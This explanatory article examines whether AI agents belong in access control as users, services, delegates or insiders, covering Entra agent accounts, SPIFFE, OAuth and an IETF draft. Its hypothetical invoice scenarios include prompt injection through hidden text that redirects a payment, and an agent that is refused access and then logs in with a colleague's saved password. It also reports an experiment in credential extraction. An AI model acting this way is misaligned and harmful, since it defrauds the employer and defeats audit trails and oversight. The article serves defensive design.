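# Should AI agents be modeled as users, services or insiders in access control?

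## How access control works and why AI agents are hard to place in it

Access control is the part of computer security that controls who may do what with an organization's data and systems. It developed around people, who log in, and programs, which run in the background and do what their authors wrote. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools with limited human supervision, so it resembles both. Before an agent can read a mailbox or change a ledger, someone has to decide what kind of actor it is. That decision determines which account the agent uses, whose permissions it has and whose name appears in the records.

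Standards bodies were still gathering opinions on how to fit AI agents into access control in early 2026. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public a list of open questions about agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Most of the questions concern identification, authentication, authorization and auditing, the established steps that any request goes through. These steps are easiest to see when a person makes the request.

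### From login to log entry

Mira is an accounts clerk. Her job lets her read the accounts of 4,000 suppliers and approve payments up to $5,000. One morning she approves a payment of $3,200.

She starts by typing her username, which claims an identity. This step is called identification. Then she enters her password, and the system compares it with what it has on file. This is authentication, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, defines as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request.

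Once Mira's identity is confirmed, the payment system still has to look up what she may do. It finds her $5,000 limit and allows the $3,200 payment. This step is authorization. If she had tried to pay $6,000, the system would have refused, even though it knew who she was. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of research on agents' permissions, complain that people often confuse authentication with authorization. The confusion matters more with agents, because a valid credential shows which agent is calling but not that anyone wanted this particular call.

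The last step is the log entry, which auditors use as evidence. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, a page from the US program that vets cloud services for government use, gives the federal rule that an entry must establish what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved. Establishing who was involved depends on the login having worked because, as the US government's *Guide to Understanding I&A* explains, identification and authentication allow the audit mechanism to connect actions with particular users. Staff then read the entries. NIST's *An Introduction to Information Security* generally classes a daily or weekly check for unauthorized attempts as monitoring and a review of several months of one user's actions as an audit, but it treats doing the work as more important than what it is called.

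The federal list has no field for the reason behind an action. This is tolerable when Mira acts, because an auditor can ask her why. Booth and colleagues ask how agents might log their intent as well as their actions, and how to tie those actions back to a human's authorization.

A principal is any actor, human or software, to which an access control system can grant or refuse permission. Mira is one, and so is the program that backs up the ledger at night. Saltzer and Schroeder call the principal "the unit of accountability", so the entity that receives permissions also answers for their use. Mira can do both, but the backup program can only hold permissions, and a person has to answer for how it uses them.

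A permission allows one kind of access, such as reading a file rather than changing it. A role is a named set of permissions for a job, so a company can define "accounts clerk" once and assign it to every clerk it hires.

Least privilege is the rule that a principal gets only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted it mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and also because it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. The current federal wording, in FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)*, applies the rule to users "or processes acting on behalf of users", which seems to cover agents already. But the rule is hard to apply because it depends on what counts as a task. Mira's role fits her job over a whole year. If she spends an afternoon on 40 invoices, she needs at most 40 of her 4,000 supplier accounts, and nobody minds that she can open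 the rest. It is harder to say whether an agent doing the same work should have that much access.

### A checker that programs cannot get around

Permissions protect a system only as well as the mechanism that enforces them. The classic account of such a mechanism is Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), which reports the work of an expert panel for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defense had been to put a barrier around the machine, clear everybody inside it to the highest level, and guard against outsiders. The panel instead assumed a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can run any program he likes.

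The panel proposed a reference monitor, a checker that stands between every program and everything the program might access. It checks each attempt to read, write or run something against a list of what is allowed. Anderson draws this list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the allowed operations in the cells. The checker must be tamper-proof, it must check every access, and it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Without that analysis and testing, they would have no grounds for believing that it meets the first two requirements.

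The Honeywell HIS 635, a computer of the time, failed because it left some accesses unchecked. Its hardware kept each program inside its own stretch of memory, but a program that wanted to read or write a file had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that hardware check switched off. The operating system itself could be counted as the checker, but the checker would then have between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

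Saltzer and Schroeder turned the demand that every access go through the checker into a general principle for all objects in a system, which they called complete mediation. They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should distrust shortcuts that reuse an earlier approval, because the permission may have changed since. The federal catalogue still carries Anderson's three requirements almost word for word as a control, but FedRAMP includes that control in none of its baselines, the standard sets of controls it applies to cloud services. In practice, the reference monitor is an ideal that systems approach to varying degrees.

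A reference monitor appeals to people worried about AI agents because it doesn't depend on the program behaving well. Anderson's panel considered the worst program a hostile person could write, so a language model that makes mistakes or has been manipulated is just one more program to check. But the monitor establishes only whether an action is permitted, not whether it is a good idea. It also leaves login to other mechanisms, and Anderson states that the concept presupposes positive identification of all users at all times. AI agents make both limits more of a problem.

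### What is different about an agent

An AI agent works in a loop. Software around a language model sends it a task and a list of tools, such as one for reading email and one for creating a payment. The model writes a call to one of the tools, the software executes the call and sends back the result, and the model writes the next call. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes the same two parts, a model and the "scaffolding" that equips it with tools, and refers to the "discretionary actions" they make possible. Access control has mostly had to deal with discretion in people.

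The loop also separates roles that one person used to hold. When Mira pays a supplier herself, she wants the payment, chooses the steps and holds the password. With an agent, as Surapani and colleagues point out, the person who asked, the model that chooses the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate. The service receives a credential and has to infer who asked, which model chose the action and which software holds the credential.

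Three properties of agents cause most of the difficulty.

An administrator can work out from a conventional program's code which tables it reads and changes, and grant exactly that access. An AI agent chooses its own steps, and may choose different ones for the same task on different days. Booth and colleagues therefore ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions it will need.

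An agent also acts for others, often several at once. Surapani and colleagues sort the parties into layers: the human user, the organization that deploys the agent, the main agent, any helper agents it starts, and the tools. These layers can conflict. A user may ask for something the organization forbids, or the organization may connect a tool that the user has no right to use. It is therefore impossible to determine what an agent may do without knowing whom it is acting for.

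An agent may also do something other than what was intended. It may make a mistake, or it may be misled by prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads that it then follows as an instruction. In January 2025, NIST described many agents as vulnerable to agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which an attacker plants the text in data the agent is likely to take in. Email is an obvious route, since anyone with the address can write to an inbox. A model may also be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims that its developers or deployers did not intend. NIST lists this separately from attacks, as a risk from "uncompromised models", which nobody has tampered with or given hostile input.

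Employees also choose their own steps, act for someone else, and sometimes make mistakes, fall for fraud or steal. Organizations manage these risks with references, contracts and the prospect of dismissal, but how much of this carries over to software is disputed. They test conventional programs, which works because a program that passed yesterday will mostly do the same thing today. An AI agent is software with much of an employee's freedom to choose its steps, and both approaches fit it badly.

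### Four models

The federal catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, has no obvious category for AI agents. Its ten examples of account types are individual, shared, group, system, guest, anonymous, emergency, developer, temporary and service. Organizations have had to borrow from other models, of which there are four main ones.

In the user model, the agent gets an account designed for one person and tied to a login, a role and a place in the organization. Other systems then handle that account much as they would a new employee's.

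In the service model, the agent gets a service account, which is an account built for a program. Administrators give that account permissions for a stated function, and the agent uses those permissions no matter who is asking.

In the delegate model, the agent receives part of a person's authority through an access token, a digital credential that specifies what its holder may do and until when. The agent can't exceed the person's permissions, and the token can restrict it further.

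In the insider model, the organization treats the agent like anyone who could use their authorized access to cause harm, knowingly or not. The organization limits what the agent can reach, monitors what it does and prepares to cut off its access.

The user, service and delegate models define who holds the authority. The insider model concerns how far to trust the holder, so an organization can combine it with any of the others. A newer type of account, made specifically for agents, is an alternative to the first three and also doesn't determine how far to trust the holder.

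### Mira's invoices

Suppose Mira now asks an agent to check 40 emailed invoices against the ledger and prepare the payments. The agent needs to read her mail, look up suppliers and create payments. If it works with Mira's permissions, it can do much more than she asked, including approving payments of up to $5,000 each. It could approve all 40 at the limit, a total of $200,000, and each approval would pass the access check.

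**The agent pays an invoice twice by mistake.** Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for $3,200 and, a week later, a reminder with the same invoice attached. The agent treats them as two bills and pays both. Both payments are under the limit, go to a real supplier and look ordinary in the log. Access control has worked as designed, but the company has lost $3,200. A tighter limit would reduce the loss, but catching the mistake requires a person or another program to compare the payments with the invoices.

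**An invoice contains hidden instructions.** The instructions, in white text on a white background, are to send this supplier's payment to a different bank account. Mira would never see them, but the agent reads them with the rest of the page. If the agent obeys, the payment system receives a request from a principal authorized to make it, even though an outsider with no account at the company chose the payment. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an outsider tricks it into using authority that the outsider lacks. Complete mediation doesn't help much, because the system checks the access and the agent has the permission.

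**The agent is refused access and uses a colleague's password that it found in a file.** One invoice comes from a supplier whose account Mira isn't allowed to access, and the ledger denies the agent access too. While searching a shared folder for the supplier's details, the agent finds a file where a colleague once saved a password. It logs in as the colleague, finds the account and finishes the job. No outsider is involved, and the agent may only have been trying to complete the task. But this time the harm begins at the login. The password is correct, so authentication succeeds. Authorization then applies the colleague's permissions, and the log records the colleague's name. If an auditor asks the colleague about the login months later, she won't know anything about it.

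## The case for giving an agent a user account

Mira's company could put her invoice agent on a user account in two ways. It could open a new account for the agent, with its own name, mailbox and permissions, as it would for a newly hired clerk. Or Mira could let the agent work inside her own login, in which case the payment system would attribute everything the agent did to her. An auditor can tell the agent's payments from Mira's only if the agent has its own account, a difference people often overlook.

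Agents commonly operate under human users' identities. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 31% said their organizations allow this, while 36% said they give an agent a dedicated identity, which need not be a user account. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* notes that organizations often use several approaches at once. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the figures are best treated as rough estimates.

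### Why an agent might need its own user account

The practical argument for a user account is that much office software supports only human users. According to *Entra Agent Users*, a set of Microsoft developer notes, an account built for a program can't have a mailbox, join a Teams chat as a participant, store files in OneDrive or appear in the organization chart. If Mira's company wants suppliers to email invoices directly to the agent and answer its questions, the agent needs an email address, which requires a user account. The company could wait for its software makers to support another kind of actor, but it needs the agent to handle invoices now.

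Another argument for user accounts is that organizations already know how to manage them for employees. When they hire a clerk, they assign a role and a manager, review the clerk's access from time to time, and close the account when the clerk leaves. Agents often arrive with none of this. Ric Smith, president of product and technology at Okta, which sells identity software, wants companies to treat agents "as a user". In TechSpective's *The Rise of AI as a New Kind of User*, he compares deploying agents without these controls to taking "somebody off the street" and giving them access.

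The bank BNY has publicly gone furthest in giving agents user accounts. By October 2025 it had more than 100 "digital employees", each an agent or a bundle of agents with a login, an email address, a human manager and performance reviews, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* later put the number at more than 130. One handles clients' questions about payments. In Microsoft's example, a fund manager in Hong Kong emails at 2 a.m. New York time to ask why a transfer hasn't settled. The digital employee reads the email, pulls records from several systems and drafts a reply for a human manager to review. A user account fits this arrangement well because the work comes in by email and the agent does one job for a long time under one manager.

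Other supporters of the employee comparison are less committed to user accounts than their headlines suggest. *Why AI agents must be treated as privileged users* (Prince, 2026) makes Okta's case at more length, but it quotes Okta product manager Jason Fehrenbach calling agents "privileged machine identities". Fehrenbach wants companies to keep an inventory of their agents, keep passwords and keys out of the agents' code, and use just-in-time access, granting a permission when a task needs it and withdrawing it soon after. Companies use these controls for administrators with powerful accounts, but all of them would work just as well on an account built for software.

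Business Insider's *Satya Nadella Says AI Agents Should Be Treated Like Human Employees* (2026) reports a June podcast interview in which Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, discussed giving agents specific permissions and auditing their work. "You need to give them identities, you need to give them sandboxes," Nadella said, and then policies to govern them. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach, and companies don't put employees such as accounts clerks in one. Nadella is asking for agents that administrators can identify and control, which is a weaker demand than giving agents the accounts that employees have.

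Microsoft also has a commercial reason to favor agents that count as users. The Information reports that Rajesh Jha, a Microsoft executive, suggested selling customers the same per-seat subscriptions for their agents that they need for people. That doesn't make the argument about mailboxes wrong, and Microsoft's technical documentation is more cautious about user accounts than its sales interest would predict.

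### How Microsoft's agent's user account works

Microsoft offers user accounts for agents through Entra, its directory and login service. The agent's user account, as Microsoft calls it, is an optional addition to an agent identity, a separate type of account that Microsoft made for agents. An agent identity can have at most one user account, which belongs only to that agent and can't be moved to another.

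In 2025 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, predicted virtual employees with their own corporate accounts and passwords, in Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* (2025). Microsoft's version has no password. Both the agent identity and its user account come from a blueprint, a template that holds the login credentials for all the agents an organization creates from it. The agent then reaches a mailbox through three requests, which the developer notes and Microsoft's reference page set out:

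1. The blueprint presents its credential to Entra and receives a first token.
2. The agent identity uses that token to get a second one in its own name.
3. The agent identity presents both tokens and names the user account it wants to act as. Entra checks that the second token matches the agent identity and issues a third token, which opens the mailbox.

The third token contains the claim idtyp=user. A claim is a labeled statement inside a token, and this one identifies the token's holder as a user, so the mail server opens the agent's mailbox just as it would open Mira's. An administrator must approve once, beforehand, what the agent may do through the account, such as sending chat messages. After that, the agent can keep getting tokens without any person taking part, until someone withdraws the approval or deletes the account.

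Microsoft calls the third step impersonation because one identity acts as another. But the account belongs to the agent, so the agent isn't impersonating a human employee.

The account has less power than an employee's might. It can't hold privileged administrator roles, and its default permissions resemble a guest's. But it can join ordinary groups, including dynamic groups that add members automatically by rule, and inherit their permissions. If a rule at Mira's company lets everyone in the accounts department open the folder of supplier contracts, an agent listed in that department can open it too, even if no one considered whether it should.

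An organization can also give the account a human manager. The manager sees the agent among their reports and can request bundles of permissions for it, but Microsoft doesn't let managers modify or delete agents. Only an administrator, an owner or a sponsor (the named person who answers for the agent) can do that. In an emergency, the manager could therefore request more access for the agent but couldn't shut it off, which is roughly the reverse of what one would want from a supervisor.

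Microsoft recommends the account only when an agent has to act as a user or reach something restricted to users. Its examples are a long-term digital employee with a mailbox and a place in the HR system, an agent that needs an interface open only to users, and an agent that works as a member of a team. For everything else, the agent identity is enough. Microsoft's planning guide also tells customers not to put agents on regular user accounts. Microsoft perhaps has the most to gain from agents as users, but it treats the user account as a way to work with software that accepts only users.

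### What a user account assumes about its holder

That advice exists because a user account comes with checks, which rely on facts about people that nobody had to write down.

A user account represents one person, who can be in one place at a time, but many agent sessions can run in parallel. Nadella, for example, often runs 100 coding agents at once. The developer notes apply a Microsoft product manager's report of seven or eight simultaneous agent sessions to each employee of a 100,000-person company. Giving every session its own user account would require more than 700,000 accounts, but an Entra directory holds 300,000 objects by default once the company has verified its web domain. The notes also reject a pool of accounts that sessions check out and return, because permissions and log entries left over from one session would attach to the next. They conclude that user accounts suit long-running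 agents and that short sessions need something lighter.

The copies could instead share an account. Microsoft's planning guide allows this for identical copies of one agent, but log entries then show which agent acted, not which copy. If one copy of Mira's agent has read a poisoned invoice and nine others haven't, the account name won't identify the affected copy.

Security software learns what normal logins look like for a person and flags any that look odd. Agents log in differently, and Microsoft warns that its detection of risky logins works less well when agents use regular user accounts.

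Permissions designed for people also depend on people being slow. Mira's $5,000 limit applies to each payment, and nobody thought to limit her payments per hour, because she gets tired. If she needs three minutes for each approval, she can approve 20 in an hour and pay out at most $100,000. An agent that needs three seconds could approve 1,200, worth up to $6 million. BNY's experience suggests such a gap is realistic, since payment validations there have gone from five or six minutes to under 30 seconds. An agent with exactly Mira's permissions could therefore do far more damage in the same time. A company can fix this by adding a limit on the total, but first it has to notice that it was relying on Mira's pace.

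The second authentication factor is harder to adapt. Many companies ask for a password and then for proof that the person has a particular phone, which an agent doesn't have. A company that gives an agent a regular account must either exempt it from this check or arrange for it to receive the codes. If the codes go to a mailbox the agent can read, they no longer provide separate proof of identity. Microsoft's planning guide lists the second-factor check among those that fail for agents, along with rules that require an approved device or acceptance of terms of use. The agent's user account avoids the problem because it has no password for a second factor to back up. Its security depends instead on the blueprint's credential, and the guide warns that a thief who gets hold of a blueprint can affect every agent created from it.

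Finally, a user account leads to a person whom an auditor can question and the company can dismiss. Disabling an agent's account stops the agent as effectively as dismissal stops an employee. But if an auditor questions the agent, the model will make up its explanation on the spot, and it may have no record of what it did that day. A manager can use BNY's performance reviews to decide whether to fix or retire a digital employee, but a person still has to be responsible for the payment.

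Dern (2025), in *AI Agents*, an article from the identity company Oasis Security, cites differences like these as proof that companies can't manage agents as employees. The points about authentication hold up. Dern's other objections, that agents have no designated owner, no standard process for limiting their access and no offboarding, describe how carelessly companies were deploying agents in early 2025. An employee-style account with a manager and a leaving date is one way to fill these gaps. But the HR processes that open and close employees' accounts don't fit how agents are created and retired, and Microsoft warns that these processes may remove an agent's access by mistake.

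### When an agent runs under a person's login

Developers usually install a coding agent on a laptop and start it from the command line, where it runs with their own permissions. GitHub warns in the documentation for its Copilot command-line agent that a shell command "can do anything your user account can do", including deleting files and publishing code. The tool therefore asks for approval before running a command that could change something. Anthropic's Claude Code works similarly in its manual mode and also asks before its file tools go outside the project folder. But an approved command can write anywhere the developer can, unless the developer turns on sandboxing to restrict it at the operating-system level.

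Developers have good reasons to run agents under their own accounts. An agent needs the same files and tools they do, and their account already has access to them, so nobody has to file a request or wait for an administrator.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post that draws on public comments responding to questions from Booth and colleagues, treats giving passwords to agents as an old mistake, because security staff have told people not to share passwords for as long as there have been passwords. The main loss is non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out a transaction so that they can't credibly deny it. Banks and hospitals depend on this. If Mira's agent pays a fraudulent invoice under her login, the log is evidence against her. She could also pay one herself and blame the agent, and the log couldn't show which of them did it.

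NIST makes the same complaint about agents that run under a local account on someone's computer. They impersonate the user, have all of the user's access, and may take actions the user didn't understand or agree to. Organizations also find it hard to keep a central list of agents on employees' laptops. Asking the user to approve each step provides limited protection, because people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading. NIST would rather confine such agents to a sandbox or a similarly restricted environment. It has less to offer online shops and other consumer services, because they have little control over a customer's agent and may be unable to tell it from the customer. Organizations have similar trouble internally, and 68% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey said they couldn't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's.

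An outage at Amazon shows how hard it can be to agree on blame. In December 2025, a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers their costs failed in one region. The Financial Times tied the failure to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that any developer tool could have caused the same failure. It told the newspaper that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected", which suggests that Kiro was working with the engineer's access. According to The Decoder's summary, the newspaper reported that the AI tools had an operator's permissions and no peer review.

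Amazon is right that this was a failure of access control. But an agent that inherits an engineer's excess access may use it on the first day if that looks like the shortest way to finish a task, whereas the engineer may go years without using it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems, which protects them from both engineers and agents.

### What a separate account leaves unsolved

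Supporters of employee-style accounts can reply that all of this counts against borrowed accounts and in favor of separate ones. NIST mostly agrees. It wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates them, though it doesn't ask for these to take the form of a user account.

Mira's company would gain considerably from giving the agent a user account, because it could let the agent prepare payments and leave the approval to her. The duplicate invoice for $3,200 would then reach Mira as a draft payment, and she might catch it. If she didn't, the log would show that the agent prepared the payment and she approved it. The account wouldn't stop the agent from logging in as a colleague with a password it found, and NIST warns that agents may do this even when their own permissions are strict. The colleague's second factor might stop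 it, which is a good reason to keep that check on human accounts even though it suits agents badly.

Labeling an account as an agent's helps only where the label is checked. Microsoft labels these accounts, and its access policies and logs can use the label. But the accounts exist to give agents access to software that requires a user, and that software treats the agent like any other user. The label also doesn't guarantee that anyone is overseeing the agent. By November 2026, organizations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's tool for managing them, and Microsoft (2026) named "who owns each agent" as one of the questions this raised.

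The account also doesn't record whom the agent is working for. Suppose Mira shares the agent with a colleague in payroll, so its account can open the salary files. Mira asks it to find out why the department is over budget, and it looks up salaries that she has no right to see. The file server gets a request from the agent's account, which has permission, and nothing in it shows that Mira asked. Tokens that name both the user and the agent are meant to supply this information, but using them means treating the agent as something other than a user.

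## The case for treating an agent as a service

Mira's company already runs some software unattended. The program that backs up the ledger at night logs in through a service account, which has permissions but no mailbox, manager or working hours. The company could create a similar account for the invoice agent, with permission to read invoices, look up suppliers and prepare payments. The agent would have the same permissions whether Mira, a colleague or a timer started it.

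Treating an agent as a service avoids some of the trouble with user accounts. A service doesn't need a phone for a second login check, and it can run in 50 copies or work at 3 a.m. without looking suspicious. But service accounts have a bad reputation among security staff, and whether they suit agents depends heavily on the kind of service account.

### Shared keys and broad permissions

An old-style service account often proves its identity with an API key, a long string of characters that the program sends with each request. An administrator creates the key, a developer pastes it into a configuration file, and it may stay there for years. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) call static keys "an antipattern for agent identity" in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. A key works for anyone who copies it and doesn't identify the caller. Replacing it is also hard because every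 program that uses it may stop working until someone installs the new one.

Agents lead companies to share keys even more widely. According to a draft submitted in August 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, companies now create agents for individual chat channels or code repositories, but the person who creates one usually isn't allowed to issue credentials for the systems it will use. In practice, all the agents in an installation end up sharing one credential, so the system at the other end can't tell which of them acted.

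Old-style accounts also tend to have more permissions than their programs need. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes a 2026 case where this happened by default. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an agent on Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google's platform for running agents, and gave it a tool for extracting credentials. The agent ran on a Google-managed service account. With the extracted credentials, the researchers could read everything in the customer project's cloud storage and download restricted Google software.

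Unit 42 planted the malicious agent itself, so the experiment shows how much a compromised agent could reach but not how easily an outsider could compromise one. The account couldn't alter Google's production software, and by default it had no permission to open the customer's email or documents. Google rewrote its documentation to explain which accounts the platform uses, and advised customers to replace the default account with a dedicated one that has only the permissions their agent needs.

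Broad defaults are convenient for a platform, because an account that has to work for every customer's agent needs every permission that any of them might use. When XM Cyber, another security company, reported related weaknesses in Vertex AI, Google replied that the services were "working as intended". But Google advised customers to use a narrower service account, which suggests that the problem was this account's permissions, not the service model.

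### How software proves what it is

Newer systems avoid stored keys. They treat the program as a workload, a running piece of software that needs an identity of its own, and issue it a fresh credential after checking what it is. A widely used standard for this is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. For Mira's agent it would work roughly like this:

1. The company gives the agent a name with two parts. One identifies the company's trust domain, the zone in which its systems accept the same issuer of identities, and the other is a path such as "accounts/invoice-agent".
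2. When the agent starts, a provisioning component collects evidence from the platform about which software is running, where and with what configuration. This is attestation.
3. The component compares the evidence with the company's rules. If it matches, the component issues a certificate that contains the agent's name and is valid for, say, an hour. The certificate goes with a new private key.
4. The agent connects to the ledger and presents the certificate. The ledger checks that the company's issuer signed it, that it hasn't expired and that the agent holds the matching key. The ledger presents a certificate too, so the agent can tell that it has reached the real ledger.
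5. Before the hour is up, the component checks again and issues a replacement.

The short lifetime limits the damage from theft. If a thief copies a one-hour credential at a random moment, it will work for another 30 minutes on average. A key that the company replaces once a year would work for another six months. A copied certificate is also useless without its private key. SPIFFE has a simpler token that works without a key, so a thief could use a copied one until it expires.

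Short-lived credentials don't help much if the attacker controls the agent itself. The malicious agent in Unit 42's experiment requested credentials from the platform each time someone called it, so a shorter lifetime would have made little difference. A short lifetime limits how long a copied credential works, but the company still has to limit what the agent can do with a valid one.

The certificate identifies the agent, but the ledger still has to determine what the agent may do. Inside one company, the ledger can look up the agent's name in its own list of permissions. Many other systems use access tokens issued under OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for giving software limited access to data. OAuth's client credentials flow lets the "client", the software asking for access, act in its own name.

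Suppose the agent needs to read supplier records. It can do this without any person taking part. It first proves its identity to the authorization server, which checks what the company allows this agent to do and returns a token whose scope covers reading supplier records but not changing them. The agent then presents the token to the supplier database, which checks it and returns the records.

In many older setups, the agent would prove its identity to the authorization server with a stored password called a client secret, which has the same problem as an API key. Kasselman and colleagues want the agent to use its short-lived workload credential instead.

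### The argument for using existing standards

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* makes the fullest case for the service model. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expires after six months unless updated or replaced. Kasselman and colleagues define an agent as a workload that repeatedly interacts with a language model and a set of tools until it finishes. Like any other workload, an agent needs a name, credentials and permission to use other systems, and standards already exist for all of these.

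Co-author Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services makes the case more bluntly in *Assembly Required*: "We don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." He complains that new proposals for agent identity kept reinventing token formats and even the idea of a workload identity, after identity specialists had spent most of two decades building tools that companies already use at enormous scale.

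This conservatism has a good security reason. According to the minutes in IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), co-author Brian Campbell warned at a June 2026 meeting that OAuth looks simple but has many security edge cases. People have had years to find those cases and write guidance on them. A new protocol for agents would probably have plenty of its own, and attackers might find them before defenders do.

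Kasselman and colleagues arrange the existing standards in layers, each of which relies on the ones below it. They call the whole arrangement an Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. From the bottom up, the layers are:

| Layer | What it does | What the draft uses |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Gives each agent one unique name | WIMSE identifiers, including SPIFFE names |
| Credentials | Let the agent prove that the name is its own | Short-lived certificates and signed tokens |
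| Provisioning | Checks the agent, then issues and renews its credentials | SPIFFE or the platform's own tools |
| Authentication | Proves the agent's identity to models, tools and other services | Certificates on both ends of a connection, or signed requests |
| Authorization | Determines what the agent may access | OAuth 2.0 |
| Monitoring and remediation | Records actions and reduces access when risks change | OpenID's Shared Signals Framework |
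| Policy | Sets the rules for the other layers | Each organization's choice |
| Compliance | Compares behavior with the rules | Each organization's choice |

Companies have started to build parts of this. Lombardo points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let customers' software log in with workload credentials instead of static keys. But a chair of the IETF's workload identity group noted in July that the three implementations differ, so using existing standards doesn't guarantee that products will work together. Yaron Sheffer said at the June meeting that the draft, which he supports, felt like a "shopping list of standards". He wanted it to explain when workload identity is enough by itself and when it also needs OAuth.

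The draft had four authors in March 2026, from Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler and Ping Identity. Nick Steele of OpenAI joined later that month and Aaron Parecki of Okta in June. Several of these companies sell identity or security products built on the standards the draft reuses, so they have a commercial interest in that reuse, but they also have more experience than most of how those standards fail.

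The content changed along with the list of authors. Kasselman and colleagues presented the draft as a proposed model in March and as proposed best practices by June. They merged the section on attestation into the one on provisioning and broadened it to cover an agent's general condition, including its configuration and surroundings. They also added a section on the agent's "mission", the task that someone gives it, usually in ordinary language. Someone or something has to translate the mission into a list of required permissions before the agent asks for access, but the draft leaves this step out of scope. That translation may be the hardest part of the process, since nobody fully knows in advance what an agent will need. The July version added a ban on letting the language model see the agent's credentials.

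The draft then went to WIMSE, the IETF working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments, which Kasselman co-chairs. According to the minutes of the July IETF meeting, several speakers supported the draft, including some from outside the author team. One participant opposed it, saying it conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload. By September, WIMSE had adopted the work and replaced Kasselman and colleagues' draft with its own, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The adopted text is a working draft that the group can still change, not a standard.

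### What attestation can't show

Attestation is much more informative about the backup program than about Mira's agent. If the platform confirms that the approved version of the backup program is running, an administrator who has read its code knows fairly well what it will do tonight.

Attestation confirms that the approved software is running with the approved configuration, but it doesn't cover the text that the model reads. When the agent reads the invoice with hidden instructions to send a payment to a different bank account, the software and configuration stay the same. The provisioning component therefore renews the certificate, the ledger accepts it, and the payment goes to the wrong account.

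Attestation may not cover the model either. In Kasselman and colleagues' diagram, the workload is only the software that runs the loop, and the language model is outside it. If another company hosts the model, Mira's company can attest the loop, but the decisions come from a system it can't inspect.

In a June review quoted in Bu's (2026) reply on the WIMSE mailing list, Sheffer argued that workload identity suits software that an organization builds and runs itself. It fits agents bought or rented from vendors less well, because the customer may be unable to attest them, issue credentials to them or control when their identities end.

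Sheffer's review also asked for the rule that keeps credentials away from the model, which he considered the part of an agent most vulnerable to prompt injection. If the model never sees a key, it can't reveal one when hidden text in an invoice tells it to. But it can still send the surrounding software a request to use the key for a bad payment. Bu therefore suggested that whatever holds the credentials should accept only narrow requests and be able to refuse them. At Mira's company, it could refuse to pay any bank account not in the supplier's record. That rule would stop this fraud regardless of what the model had read, but someone has to think of it beforehand.

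The rule helps less with the colleague's password that the agent found in a shared folder, because the company never issued that password to the agent and so can't hide it from the model in the same way. Moving programs to short-lived credentials should at least leave fewer of their passwords in files, though people will keep saving their own.

### When a changed agent needs a new identity

Suppose the company approves Mira's agent when it can only read invoices and look up suppliers. In March a developer rewrites the agent's instructions. In April the company switches it to a newer model, and in May it adds a tool for creating payments. The agent is still called "accounts/invoice-agent", but it isn't obvious whether it is still the agent the company approved.

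Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as the workload identity lasts. They also let the provisioning component use evidence about the software and its configuration to decide which identifier to issue. An organization could therefore keep an agent's identifier when its software or configuration changes, or issue a new one after each change.

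If every edit to an agent's instructions creates a new identity, administrators have to grant its permissions again each time, and auditors have to piece together its history from dozens of identities. Administrators would probably end up approving new identities automatically, without reviewing what had changed. But if the identity never changes, an approval given when the agent could only read invoices still applies once it can pay them.

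A reasonable compromise would be to keep the identifier permanent and separately record the properties that can change, since Kasselman and colleagues let a credential carry extra details about the agent. Mira's agent would keep its name, and its credential would also list the version of its model, instructions and tools. The supplier database could ignore the list, while the payment system could reject any version that nobody had reviewed. Adding a payment tool should trigger a review, but correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions shouldn't.

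Even a complete list of versions would miss some changes. If a provider updates a hosted model without changing its version name, the credential will be out of date. Some agents also keep notes between tasks, so an agent that saved false information from a poisoned invoice on Monday may behave differently on Tuesday with the same model, instructions and tools.

Sheffer pointed out that an agent's identifier has to remain traceable after the agent is retired, or an investigator who finds it in an old log won't know what it refers to. He asked for a retirement stage, but the July version still describes only two phases for credentials, issuing and renewing them.

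### One account for many users

A service account doesn't solve the problem of the shared agent that looked up salaries for Mira. One fixed set of permissions is harmless for the backup program, because nobody asks it questions, but riskier for an agent that takes requests from several people.

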